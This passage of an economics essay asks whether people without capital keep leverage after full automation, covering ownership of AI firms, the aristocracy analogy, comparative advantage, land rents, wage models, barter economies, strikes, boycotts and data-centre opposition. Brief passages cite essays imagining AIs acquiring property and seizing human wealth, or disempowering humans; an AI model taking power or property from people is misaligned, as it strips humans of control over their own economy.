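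The founders choose only part of Anthropic's board. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and its existing trustees appoint new trustees. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, but neither can vote on general matters. So in November 2026, seven founders and four trustees together chose the directors of a company worth well over a trillion dollars.

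Anthropic's arrangement is unusual in its details, but other companies also separate votes from ownership. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that 41 per cent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. This separation matters more for leverage than how equally shares are distributed, because a retired teacher with an index fund may profit from automation without getting any say in what the machines do.

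Chips and computing capacity also come from a small number of companies. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD and many of their rivals, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. Several of these companies now also own shares in AI developers. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC's investment arm. Five of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

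The same company can be a supplier, lender and part-owner at once. Broadcom supplies equipment to Anthropic, offers it financing to help pay the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, such as a say over when Anthropic can draw on financing. Zinner adds that this does not show any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure.

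Even so, none of these companies owns the whole supply chain. Nvidia designs chips but relies on others to make them, and the chipmakers rely on others for their machines. Owners still need one another even if they no longer need workers, and any of them could block the others' production. A dispute between them might give ordinary people a chance to resist, but only if people had something to offer one side.

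### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Beren Millidge, in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, gives a major historical example of owners losing their position during a technological revolution. Before industrialisation, a small class of landowning aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics in almost every society. Because the new factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, these aristocrats should have been perfectly placed to own the industrial economy as well. Instead, within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players at best, through violence in many countries but peacefully in others.

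Millidge thinks the kind of capital that mattered changed from land to factories and mines, which offered riskier but far higher returns. Aristocrats could in principle have sold their estates and bought shares across the new industries, but many of the firms that grew fastest did not exist yet or belonged to industrialists who started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Someone who buys an index fund today has a similar problem, because the fund holds companies that are already large and misses most start-ups.

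Landlords also lost the ability to take most of what other people produced. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, and the tenant had few other ways to live, so the landlord could take nearly everything beyond what the tenant needed to survive. A factory produced far more on the same land, and the factory owner knew much better than the landlord what the site was worth. Because landlords competed for tenants, they could charge only a market rent, and the factory owner kept the rest.

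The losses then compounded. If newcomers capture 1 per cent of the economy from the existing owners in each round of growth, the original owners' share takes about 69 rounds to halve. If they capture half, the original owners hold about 3 per cent after five rounds. Millidge believes that incumbents probably kept less than half of the new value during the Industrial Revolution, and that the same is true today.

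One reader of the essay doubted its history, objecting that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that nobles made up 3 to 4 million of the 170 to 190 million people in eighteenth-century Europe, and that hardly any of their descendants live off land now. The surviving families in Britain and elsewhere may be comfortable, but they no longer run their countries. This supports Millidge's claim, which is about relative power. He also thinks many descendants of aristocrats live better than they would have without industrialisation.

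The comparison is a weaker guide to a future in which AI systems obey their owners. In Millidge's essay, the newcomers are AIs that acquire property, as industrialists once did, and humanity as a whole is the aristocracy. If AIs only work for their owners, they cannot become a rival class. To illustrate this, another reader imagined an industrial revolution in which aristocrats who held a given percentage of the capital also had the complete loyalty of that percentage of the industrialists and workers. Those aristocrats would have kept most of what they had. Newcomers might still capture something in each round, but far less than half.

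Even if today's owners were displaced as the aristocracy was, people without capital might not benefit. The fall of the aristocracy is good evidence that a ruling class can lose its place when technology changes, but ordinary people gained from it largely because the new technology still depended on them. The industrialists who displaced the landlords needed workers, and as they built more factories, wages eventually rose and workers gained the power to strike. A new group of owners with fully automated factories would not need workers.

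### Changes that would only reshuffle the owners

Large families have often broken up fortunes. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild inherits a sixteenth. But a fortune can grow faster than heirs divide it. At a 5 per cent return, fully reinvested, it grows a little more than fourfold in 30 years, so each of four heirs ends up slightly richer than the parent. At 20 per cent, it grows about 237-fold. Alexander imagines that artificial wombs and robot nannies could let a rich person have thousands of children, which might again divide fortunes faster than they grow. But he doubts this will matter much, since some plutocrats will choose not to divide their fortunes.

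Heirs can also waste their money. Trammell and Patel think this would be the only limit on family fortunes after full automation, and they expect families to guard against it with trusts that stop descendants from spending too fast. Even if heirs did spend extravagantly, the money might not reach people without capital. When an heir builds a palace today, part of the money goes to builders and gardeners. If robots did that work, that part would go to the robots' owners.

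Investors may also back the wrong companies. Alexander notes that IBM did not get rich from the computing revolution, nor Yahoo from the internet. Trammell and Patel similarly note that most of the gains from railways went to people who used them to buy and sell goods. The public benefited because many people had goods to sell and wages to spend. In an automated economy, the customers who gain from AI might mostly be other companies.

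The deepest objection, made by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Dos Capital*, is that Trammell and Patel assume everyone will respect private property indefinitely and at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies. People have often seized the wealth of groups that were rich but had little other power. Mowshowitz mainly worries that AIs would do this to humans. If AIs are obedient, the danger comes from the people who give them orders, because shareholders without votes or soldiers would keep their property only as long as those people respected their claim to it.

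Today's rich could therefore lose their ownership suddenly, for instance if a government took over the data centres. This is a strong reason to doubt that the heirs of present shareholders will own everything forever. It is a much weaker reason to expect wider ownership, because a group strong enough to seize the data centres would not need to share them.

### Changes that could help people who own nothing

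Competition between AI companies is more promising, mainly for political reasons. Alexander suggests that if several large developers were locked in a stalemate, none could gather enough allies to overthrow the government, so normal democratic rules would still apply. Voters who tolerate great wealth while capitalism drives growth might become less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats", and might tax them until their fortunes stopped growing faster than the economy. He finds this outcome "pretty likely", but it depends on the separate premise that elections will still matter after workers have lost their economic importance.

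Competition would also lower prices, which could help anyone with some income, such as a small pension or a monthly payment from the state. Someone with no income still could not buy food, however cheap it became. Mowshowitz makes this point against people who trust free markets to solve the problem, and says that those without capital would then have to live on charity from governments or private donors. He expects that even a small group with complete control would probably give some, since it would cost them so little, but would want to keep control.

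A regular payment could turn some recipients into owners. Alexander imagines a basic income of $50,000 a year in an economy where investments grow a thousandfold annually. Anyone who invested half of the first payment would have $25 million a year later. A thousandfold return is an extreme assumption, but the reasoning also works with lower returns, as long as small investors can earn the same rate as large ones. However, a person who can count on the payments, and on keeping what they buy, is no longer in the position the argument describes.

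Open-weight models would spread one part of AI production, the models themselves, without anyone having to make payments. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it. Alexander mentions many smaller institutions with open-source AIs as another way to prevent a single group from taking power. Nobody could cut off a town or a trade union from a model it had already downloaded. If the published models were as good as the private ones, developers of private models could no longer charge much for access.

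But free models would make the things needed to run them more valuable. If everyone had the same software, output would depend on who had the chips, electricity and robots, and their owners would collect much of the income that the developers had lost. Giving hardware away once would not solve this for long. If hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year, as Albrecht thinks plausible, a powerful computer given to a household would be worth about a sixth of its original price after five years. To replace it, the household would need something to sell, either to the hardware owners or to other people who had lost their wages.

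## Whether people without capital could live by trading with one another

People who had lost their wages could still work, and they would still need food, homes and care. The argument's third premise is that people without capital could not live by producing for and trading with one another in an economy separate from the automated one.

It seems at first that people without capital could live by trading with one another. Farmers, builders, nurses and teachers already provide much of what people need, and they will still have their skills after robot factories open. A farmer who wants lessons for a child and a teacher who wants food can trade regardless of what the owners of capital do. Restrepo's zone without AGI, where workers keep producing in the old way, formalizes this idea.

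Cheap machine-made goods would not necessarily ruin such an economy. The farmer might prefer an AI tutor to the human teacher, but would have to pay for it with something the tutor's owner wanted. Some members would lose customers to machines, but the group as a whole could import only what it could pay for, and would have to make the rest itself. Because of comparative advantage, it would probably have something to export.

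### Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage

A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than anyone else would. Even someone who is worse than a machine at everything has a comparative advantage in something. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2026) imagines an amount of computing that could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor provides an appointment worth $200. The owner of the computing would make $1,000 less by using it for the appointment, so the human doctor keeps the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

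But gains from trade can be too small to live on. Suppose that a person needs three loaves of bread a day, and that people and robots can either bake or mend shirts:

| Producer | Loaves baked in a day | Shirts mended in a day | Loaves given up per shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Person with a field | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Person without a field | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The person with a field does better by baking. They eat three of the loaves and trade the fourth to the robot's owner for nearly one mended shirt, which saves them almost half a day's mending. Someone who loses the field and can get only enough grain for one loaf a day does better by mending shirts. The robot's owner pays almost a loaf for each, so this person earns nearly two loaves a day. Trade almost doubles their income, but that income is still too low to survive on.

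Comparative advantage guarantees only that people do at least as well by trading as they would without trade. People who could live on what they own can therefore still live if they trade with machines, but those who could not have no such guarantee.

Smith largely agrees. In 2026 he added to his 2024 essay that he had claimed only that plentiful, well-paid jobs were possible. They depend on something that limits the amount of AI without limiting people. Computing power might be such a limit, because chip factories have become steadily more expensive while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that energy does not limit the supply of chips. But if owners could turn energy directly into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. He therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land.

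Another objection is that owners can keep adding machines. A commenter on the forum post *What About the Horses?* notes that examples of comparative advantage usually assume a fixed number of workers, but manufacturers could produce engines faster than breeders could produce horses. In the medical example, owners might add computing until additional engineering was worth less than $1,000, and then AI would take the doctor's patients as well.

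Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's best uses, so the value of computing keeps rising however much of it there is. But in Restrepo's model, when computing limits automation, the value of each unit of computing falls during the transition and then settles at a fixed level, so the doctor's pay would stop growing too.

Horses are the usual cautionary example. *Will We Ever Run Out of New Jobs?* quotes figures showing that their number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses were still relatively good at pulling things, and Smith notes that feeding them was getting cheaper. But keeping them took city land and people's time, both of which had become more valuable for other uses. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because horses could not own the land they lived on or trade with each other.

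### Competing with machines for land

People and machines both need land, energy and materials. A reader of Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, an optimistic essay about trade between people and AI, objected that human comparative advantage might exist only in theory. If AI can do the same work with fewer resources than it takes to keep a person alive, it would be more profitable to use those resources to run more AI.

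Suppose a family of five rents one hectare. It harvests 3 tonnes of grain a year and needs to eat 1, so it can pay at most 2 tonnes in rent. If a company that wants to cover the field with solar panels offers the landlord the equivalent of 2.5 tonnes, the family has to leave, even though it farms as well as before and its neighbours may still want its grain. A hectare for five people is realistic, because the world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, or a fifth of a hectare per person.

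If the family owns the hectare, it benefits from the company's offer. It can refuse and go on farming, or accept 2.5 tonnes a year, eat 1 and spend the rest. But owners can still lose their land. If its rental value rises to 10 tonnes and the government taxes that value at 35 per cent, the family owes 3.5 tonnes, more than its whole harvest. It could lease the field to the company and live well on what remained after tax, but it could not stay and farm. A government could also change the law to take the land, or fail to stop somebody else from seizing it.

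Restrepo's argument about the zone without AGI also depends on ownership. If the zone had to compete for land and energy, he expects AGI would help expand the supply of both, and wages and rents combined would still rise. He argues that people would therefore be better off collectively, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This is true of humanity as a whole, but people who own no land or energy would gain nothing from higher rents.

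Trammell and Patel attribute only 5 per cent of world income to natural resources, and so far that share shows few signs of rising. They price Montana pasture at around $920 an acre, or about $2,300 a hectare. At a 5 per cent return, a hectare would rent for about $115 a year, the price of a little over half a tonne of grain at $200 a tonne. Pasture that cheap would probably not yield 3 tonnes of grain a hectare, but there is clearly still a lot of land that nobody is competing for. Trammell and Patel think the resource share may stay low for a long time, although they expect it to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world.

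However, rents could rise steeply even if natural resources keep a low share of income. If the economy grows a hundredfold and natural resources still earn 5 per cent of income, their owners receive a hundred times as much. If the rent on the Montana hectare rose in proportion, it would reach nearly 60 tonnes of grain, assuming that grain kept its price relative to other goods. No family could pay that from a harvest of 3 tonnes. Trammell and Patel's figure is therefore reassuring about the next few years, while the economy is near its present size, but much less so about a period of explosive growth. Rents on remote farmland might rise less, since solar panels and data centres do not need fertile soil and could be built in deserts.

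Under some assumptions, rents would not rise. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with one machine-made good and one good in fixed supply, such as land. Automation raises the price of land only if people spend less in total on the machine-made good, which leaves them more to spend on land. If they buy so much more of the machine-made good that their total spending on it rises, land gets cheaper. But in this model people use land only for enjoyment and machines need none, so the model leaves out the competition that drove the family off its field.

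Markets have taken essentials away from poor people before. Smith mentions that farming companies use most of the Colorado River's water, which has sometimes left nearby households short. He also mentions cash crops, which are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. He expects most governments to step in before AI starves anyone. This is plausible for a democracy whose voters still have power, but people there would depend on elections as well as trade to survive.

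### Forecasts of wages below subsistence

People would not need a separate economy if the automated one kept paying them enough to live on. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call labour strongly redundant if machines can do every valuable task for less than it costs to keep a worker alive. Labour is weakly redundant if the market wage falls below that cost, which can happen even if some work still needs people. In their example, an economy needs someone to switch on the machines every morning. The job is essential, but so many people could do it that it would pay almost nothing.

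Workers could become redundant fairly soon after machines first became able to replace them. If a machine that could do a worker's job cost $1 billion, and the cost halved every two years, it would take about 40 years to fall to $1,000. Automation would also make food and clothing cheaper, so people could survive on less money. But Korinek and Juelfs think wages would probably fall faster than the cost of living if machines kept improving relative to people at turning energy and raw materials into goods.

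Work like that in Imas's relational sector, also called "nostalgic jobs", could keep wages up if customers could tell humans from machines, still preferred humans, and had enough income to pay them. People in a separate economy could employ each other as priests, for example, but that would bring in nothing from outside unless capital owners also wanted human priests.

Owners of capital would still have customers if everyone else ran out of money. Korinek and Juelfs reject as a fallacy the common objection that owners need other people to buy their goods, because machines could produce goods for other machines to use, and human owners could spend their income from capital.

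Matthew Barnett gives a more detailed model of falling wages in an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Its main equation is:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is physical capital such as factories and roads, and W is land or any other resource that investment cannot increase. The exponents add to 1. AGI counts as labour here because it can do anything a worker can, so deploying it is like adding an enormous number of workers. Wages again equal what one more worker would add to output.

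In this equation, each exponent equals the share of income that goes to that input. If land's share is 5 per cent, to match Trammell and Patel's figure, and labour and capital receive 65 and 30 per cent, a thousandfold expansion with no change in technology has these effects:

| What grows a thousandfold | Wage compared with before | Rent per hectare compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 9% | 89 times |
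| Labour and capital | 71% | 708 times |
| Labour, capital and land | 100% | unchanged |

Wages would crash if AI multiplied much faster than factories, roads and other equipment. Barnett considers this possible because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would take enormous effort. If AI also helped to build the equipment, wages would fall much more slowly. Using the same exponents, labour and capital would have to grow about a millionfold to halve the wage, and better technology could easily offset that fall. But rent rises in both cases, so a family trying to farm rented land would struggle long before someone with a job did. Wages could fall faster than this equation implies if land or energy were harder to economise on.

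Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, adding more AI lowers wages. In an economy of humans, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers would die and labour would become scarce again. If AI can do the work, wages could fall as low as the cost of running the AI, which might be less than the cost of feeding a person.

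Barnett guesses a chance of about 1 in 3 that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and 2 in 3 within 100. He did not derive these numbers from the equation. The 20-year figure seems high if robots spread much more slowly than software. He stresses that he is not predicting starvation, since people might live on dividends, welfare or charity. People without capital would have no dividends, and would depend on others choosing to provide welfare or charity.

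### Historical attempts to live outside the main economy

Argentina's barter clubs show how quickly people can set up their own economy. About 20 neighbours started the first club near Buenos Aires in 1995, and members later paid each other with paper notes called *créditos*. When the government froze bank deposits in December 2001 and the economy collapsed, many people who had run out of pesos but still had time and skills joined. By mid-2002 the clubs had perhaps 2.5 million participants, although estimates vary. Members baked, cut hair, repaired things and sold old clothes.

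Most of the clubs had closed or shrunk drastically by the end of 2003. Organisers issued too many notes, forgers added more, and prices soared. Food also ran short, partly because bakers needed flour and cooking oil, which suppliers would sell only for pesos. Then the government began paying a monthly benefit to about two million households, the economy recovered, and people had less reason to barter. Better management might have prevented the inflation, but bakers would still have needed pesos for flour, because members had plenty of labour to offer each other but very few owned farms or mills.

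The Mondragon cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country have lasted since 1956 and employ around 70,000 people. Most of their workers are owners. New members pay in roughly a year's wages at the lowest grade, usually in instalments, and the cooperatives keep part of their profits as shared reserves. They founded their own bank in 1959. They also move workers from struggling firms to healthier ones, and when the appliance maker Fagor failed in 2013, other cooperatives took in many of its members.

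But Mondragon is part of the wider economy. It sells machinery, car parts and groceries to outsiders and has to compete with ordinary companies. Its members built up their capital while outsiders were still willing to pay for what their labour produced. Workers could do the same today, but starting would be much harder once they had lost their wages.

For centuries, English villagers grazed animals and gathered fuel on common land, which made them less dependent on employers, though few could live from the commons alone. Parliament ended many of these arrangements through enclosure, which turned common land into private property. Between 1604 and 1914 it passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts, covering about 6.8 million acres, or a fifth of England. Villagers who had used the commons only by custom often received nothing, and many small owners sold their new plots because they could not afford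 the legal costs and fencing.

Through enclosure, landowners with influence in Parliament could end an established way of living by changing the law, though historians still disagree about how many families enclosure impoverished and how much it improved farming. The villagers who lost their rights could at least look for work on farms or in factories, which people might not be able to do after full automation.

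Colonisation destroyed economies that had supported whole societies for thousands of years. Carvalho describes how colonial governments confiscated land, took children from their families and suppressed hunting, fishing and communal rituals. As a result, many indigenous societies could no longer produce as they had before.

A US law of 1887, the Dawes Act, shows how a people can lose land they already hold. Native Americans numbered about 250,000 and held 138 million acres, more than 500 acres each. The law divided reservations into family plots and opened the rest to settlers. By 1934 Native Americans had lost about 90 million acres. They lost some in sales of the "surplus" land, some through fraud, and some because families who received full title to their plots could not pay the taxes they then owed. They had started with far more land per person than a separate economy would need today,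 so a shortage of land did not cause the loss.

Colonial governments in Africa often demanded cash taxes from farmers who fed themselves, in order to get their labour. The taxes forced many of them to earn wages in mines or on settlers' farms. Owners with robots would not need anyone's labour, so they would not have this reason to break up a separate economy, though they might still want its land.

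### What cheap AI and robots would add

Carvalho also worries about the loss of skills. If students see AI outperform them, they have less reason to learn, and the next generation has fewer people to learn from. A separate economy founded after decades of automation might have few members who knew how to farm or set a broken bone.

Open-weight models could help people without capital live by trading with one another. A village could download one and ask it how to diagnose an illness, plan irrigation or repair a pump. Carvalho thinks that even AGI that could run on a home computer would reduce the concentration of power but not end it, because power might shift to the companies that build products on top of the models, and governments might restrict the models on security grounds.

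Cheap robots would make a separate economy more productive, but they would help people who own land more than people who rent it. Suppose a robot doubles the family's harvest from 3 tonnes to 6. If the family owns its hectare, it keeps the extra 3 tonnes. If it rents, it can pay up to 5 tonnes in rent and keep the 1 tonne it needs to eat. A company with the same robot doesn't have to feed a family from the harvest, so it could outbid them by offering almost 6.

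A separate economy would also have to buy many things from outside. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and even a community of a million people would struggle to make its own solar panels, batteries, motors, fertiliser and antibiotics. Automation should make these imports cheaper, but it would also lower the price of any grain the community exported. Members would do better to sell things that owners could not easily produce for themselves, such as handmade goods or the use of some of their land.

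Suppliers might also stop making what poor people need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that an economy could become so specialised in serving AI that it no longer maintained the infrastructure and supply chains people depend on. That paper is about humans losing influence to AI systems, but the same thing could happen if a few owners controlled the AI, because a manufacturer loses little by dropping customers who can barely pay. Automated factories might make small orders cheap enough to be worth filling. Otherwise, people without capital would have to rely on stockpiles of goods such as medicines and batteries, which degrade over time.

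### What a separate economy would need

A separate economy would first need secure land. At a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person, a billion people would need 200 million hectares, about an eighth of the world's cropland. A fifth of a hectare of Montana pasture would cost less than $500. Good cropland costs several times more, but many workers in rich countries could afford it while they still have wages. However, many Americans have no net wealth, and most workers in poor countries have far less to spend. Buyers would also need protection from taxes that rise with the land's market value, or a reliable way to earn the money to pay them.

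Members would also need their own sources of energy, because otherwise they would have to pay as much for electricity as data centres were willing to. They would need tools they could repair, and enough exports to pay for replacements when they couldn't. A group that had all this would own a fair amount of capital, so its members would no longer be people without capital in the full sense. The premise is therefore strongest for people who own nothing, and much weaker for those who acquire land and equipment before their wages disappear.

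Finally, their neighbours would have to leave them alone. Owners would lose very little by tolerating a few thousand people on poor land in Montana, but they might want an eighth of the world's cropland. Unless the members could defend the land themselves, they would depend on courts and governments to enforce their title to it.

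## Strikes, boycotts and disruption as sources of leverage

People who cannot live apart from the automated economy have to bargain with its owners. According to the argument's fourth premise, they would have no leverage because nobody would need their labour. But besides refusing to work, people can put pressure on the owners by refusing to buy, blocking construction or threatening to cause damage.

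### Being needed and being able to disrupt

Trammell and Patel suggest that power can come from being necessary for production or from being able to destroy things. For example, the engineers at a power station are necessary because it stops if they stay at home. Someone who could wreck the station would have power over its owners without working there. Full automation would make the engineers unnecessary, but it would not by itself stop anyone from causing damage.

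A simple bargaining example shows how much each kind of power is worth. Suppose that owners and everyone else can have 100 between them if they cooperate, and that they split equally whatever they gain by reaching an agreement. If O is what the owners would have without an agreement and P is what everyone else would have, then everyone else receives:

(100 − O + P) / 2

| Situation | Owners without agreement | Everyone else without agreement | Owners with agreement | Everyone else with agreement |
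|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners need workers | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Full automation | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Full automation with a credible threat | 70 | −10 | 90 | 10 |

An agreement adds 80 when owners can make only 20 alone, and workers get half of that, but it adds nothing when owners can make all 100 alone. In the last row, the population can destroy 30 of the owners' output at a cost of 10 to itself. A fight would leave the two sides with a total of 60, so avoiding it saves 40. Each side gets half of the saving, which takes the population from −10 to 10.

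The assumption of an equal split probably overstates what workers would get. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that an employer could live for a year or two on savings, while many workers could not last a week without a job. A strike fund helps because it raises P. If strikers in the first row had 10 to live on, they would get 45 instead of 40.

### Strikes in a partly automated economy

Automation can strengthen the workers it does not replace. Suppose 100 workers share the 40 in the first row, or 0.4 each. If machines replace 90 of them and the other 10 can still stop the same amount of production, those 10 would share the 40 and get 4 each. The 90 who were replaced would have no labor left to withhold.

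Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, describes France in similar terms. Services make up about 80 per cent of its economy, but strikes in the remaining 20 per cent can still paralyse the country. Office workers therefore free-ride on the ability of truck drivers and dockers to shut everything down. In Borretti's account, a group has power only if it can fight or withhold vital work, and if its members can coordinate. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were too scattered and too poorly educated to exploit this. Workers in Imas's relational sector could organise easily but would have nothing vital to withhold.

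Borretti admits that this account is hard to falsify, since under it democracies could look healthy until machines replace the last vital workers. The account also assumes that those workers would use their power for everyone else. Unions sometimes strike in sympathy with others, but they mostly bargain for their own members.

Even vital workers have leverage only if employers cannot replace them in time. Nearly 13,000 US air traffic controllers walked out in August 1981, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them two days later. Supervisors, military controllers and those who stayed at work kept more than half of flights running. The union lost, though the government needed years to rebuild the workforce. AI could make replacement much faster, because a company can copy software as soon as a strike begins.

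### Recent strikes over automation

About 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas on 1 October 2024. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, wanted much higher pay and a ban on automated equipment. JPMorgan analysts had estimated that a strike would cost the US economy $3.8 billion to $4.5 billion a day, or roughly $85,000 to $100,000 per striker, though the economy would later recover some of the loss. The strike ended after three days, when employers offered a 62 per cent raise over six years. The two sides settled the dispute over automation in January 2025 with a contract that keeps an earlier ban on fully automated equipment and allows other new technology only with protections for jobs. The contract expires in 2030.

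Hollywood's writers and actors won limits on AI in 2023, after strikes of 148 and 118 days. Studios cannot make writers use AI, and they need an actor's consent to create a digital replica. Video game performers struck from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI. They won similar rules on consent and the right to suspend that consent during a strike. Without this right, a company could use replicas of the striking performers to continue production.

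The clearest dispute over robots has been at Hyundai. In June 2026, the carmaker's South Korean union was ready to strike for job protections against Atlas, a humanoid robot from Hyundai's subsidiary Boston Dynamics (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). The union struck for a total of 60 hours over the year, including its first full-day strike in a decade. According to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), the company lost about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (roughly $1.5 billion) in sales to the strikes. Hyundai's own estimate was lower, at more than 1 trillion won (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*).

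The tentative deal in August gave workers an extra 100,000 won a month in base pay, a bonus of more than four months' salary and a further payment of 12.5 million won. Hyundai also agreed to share information with the union about new projects. Workers seem to have done much better on pay than on control over robots. Hyundai plans to use Atlas first at a plant in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union cannot call a strike.

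These strikes show that workers still have considerable leverage, but also that this leverage depends on how much it would cost to replace them. In the bargaining example, if machines could do all the workers' jobs at a cost of 30, owners could get 70 without an agreement. Workers would then get 15 instead of 40, even if nobody bought the machines. A strike that wins a large raise also gives the employer a stronger reason to buy the machines.

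Workers have occasionally given up this kind of leverage for money while they still had it. In 1960, employers at US West Coast ports agreed to pay $29 million over several years into a fund for dockworkers in return for being allowed to mechanise. The same year, East Coast employers began paying royalties on shipping containers to make up for the work containers eliminated, and dockworkers there still receive them. Deals like these are probably a better model for other workers than a temporary ban, since the payments continued after many of the jobs had gone.

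### Boycotts and the need for customers

A boycott withholds money instead of labour, so people need money to take part in one. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, made up about three-quarters of the city's bus passengers when they began a boycott in 1955. They stayed off the buses for 381 days, which cost the company most of its fares, although it took a Supreme Court ruling to end segregated seating. Poorer customers matter less to the US economy as a whole. Moody's Analytics estimated in early 2025 that the highest-earning 10 per cent of Americans accounted for about half of consumer spending.

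Companies could sell to owners and machines instead of to everyone else, as Korinek and Juelfs argue, and server farms could replace farms that feed people. This weakens the common expectation that owners will keep everyone else employed, or at least supplied with money, so that companies have customers. People without wages could also keep buying if they received government benefits.

If those benefits come from the owners, however, the recipients gain little leverage by spending them. Suppose owners pay $100 in tax and the recipients spend it in the owners' shops. The owners get their $100 back but have given away $100 worth of goods. They might gain from this in a slump, when factories would otherwise stand idle, but in normal times they could use the same machines to make something for themselves.

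The transition might be different, because companies would still have factories, shops and brands designed for a mass market. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. Each firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings but bears only part of the loss in sales.

Suppose seven identical firms pay each worker $100, and AI can do a worker's job for $70. A worker who is replaced earns $30 elsewhere and would have spent half of the lost $70 on the industry's products. Replacing that worker saves the firm $30 and costs the industry $35 in sales. The seven firms share the lost sales equally, so the firm loses $5 and comes out $25 ahead. But if all seven replace their workers, each firm saves $30 per worker and loses $35 in sales.

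Firms would automate even if they knew about the damage they would all share. Each firm earns more by automating, regardless of what the others do, so firms would break any promise to hold back unless someone could enforce it. A monopolist would keep its workers because it would bear the whole loss. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage.

The model also shows why firms' need for customers may not protect workers for long. If the cost of doing the job with AI falls to $30, replacing a worker saves $70, twice the $35 in lost sales. If adopting AI has no other cost, the firms then gain by replacing everyone, even though they all lose customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas usually assume instead that each further task is harder to automate than the last. With their illustrative numbers, seven firms automate 65 per cent of tasks, although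 automating 35 per cent would maximise their combined profit.

Their baseline model assumes that owners buy none of the industry's products, which makes the loss of workers' spending especially damaging. They find that some excess automation remains even when owners do buy them. This finding could persuade owners to support a tax on automation, the only policy studied that fully corrects the problem. But it would not give displaced workers leverage, because they cannot offer to resume spending money they no longer have.

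### Local opposition to data centres

Opponents of data centres have disrupted the AI industry even though it does not depend on them. They object mostly to data centres' noise and use of electricity, water and land, and they usually work through planning boards, courts and elections. In July 2026, protests and lawsuits led one company to abandon a 2,100-acre project beside a Civil War battlefield in Virginia, S&P Global reported. That month, New York became the first US state to pause construction of large data centres, for up to a year (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*).

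Several organisations have counted the affected projects. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks the opposition, published its first-quarter figures in *Q1 2026* (2026), and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported its second-quarter figures. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gave a third-quarter count by the firm Relae. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) used public records and a survey of officials.

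| Period in 2026 | Who counted | Outcome | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June | Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September | Relae, in McLaren | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| July to September | Heatmap News | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |
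| January to September | Heatmap News | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion |

The counts use different methods, and one is twice as high as another for the same three months. Heatmap News thinks its own total is too low, since only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment. But opponents did not cause every failure. The consultancy Exponent (2025) noted that Data Center Watch's first report included projects that no local group had opposed, and cases where a company withdrew one plan and submitted a similar one nearby.

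On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Nine of the 40 votes were non-binding, but the others included five complete bans and twelve partial ones. More than half of the 41 contests were in Ohio, where an October poll found that 71 per cent of people supported a temporary ban on new construction (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

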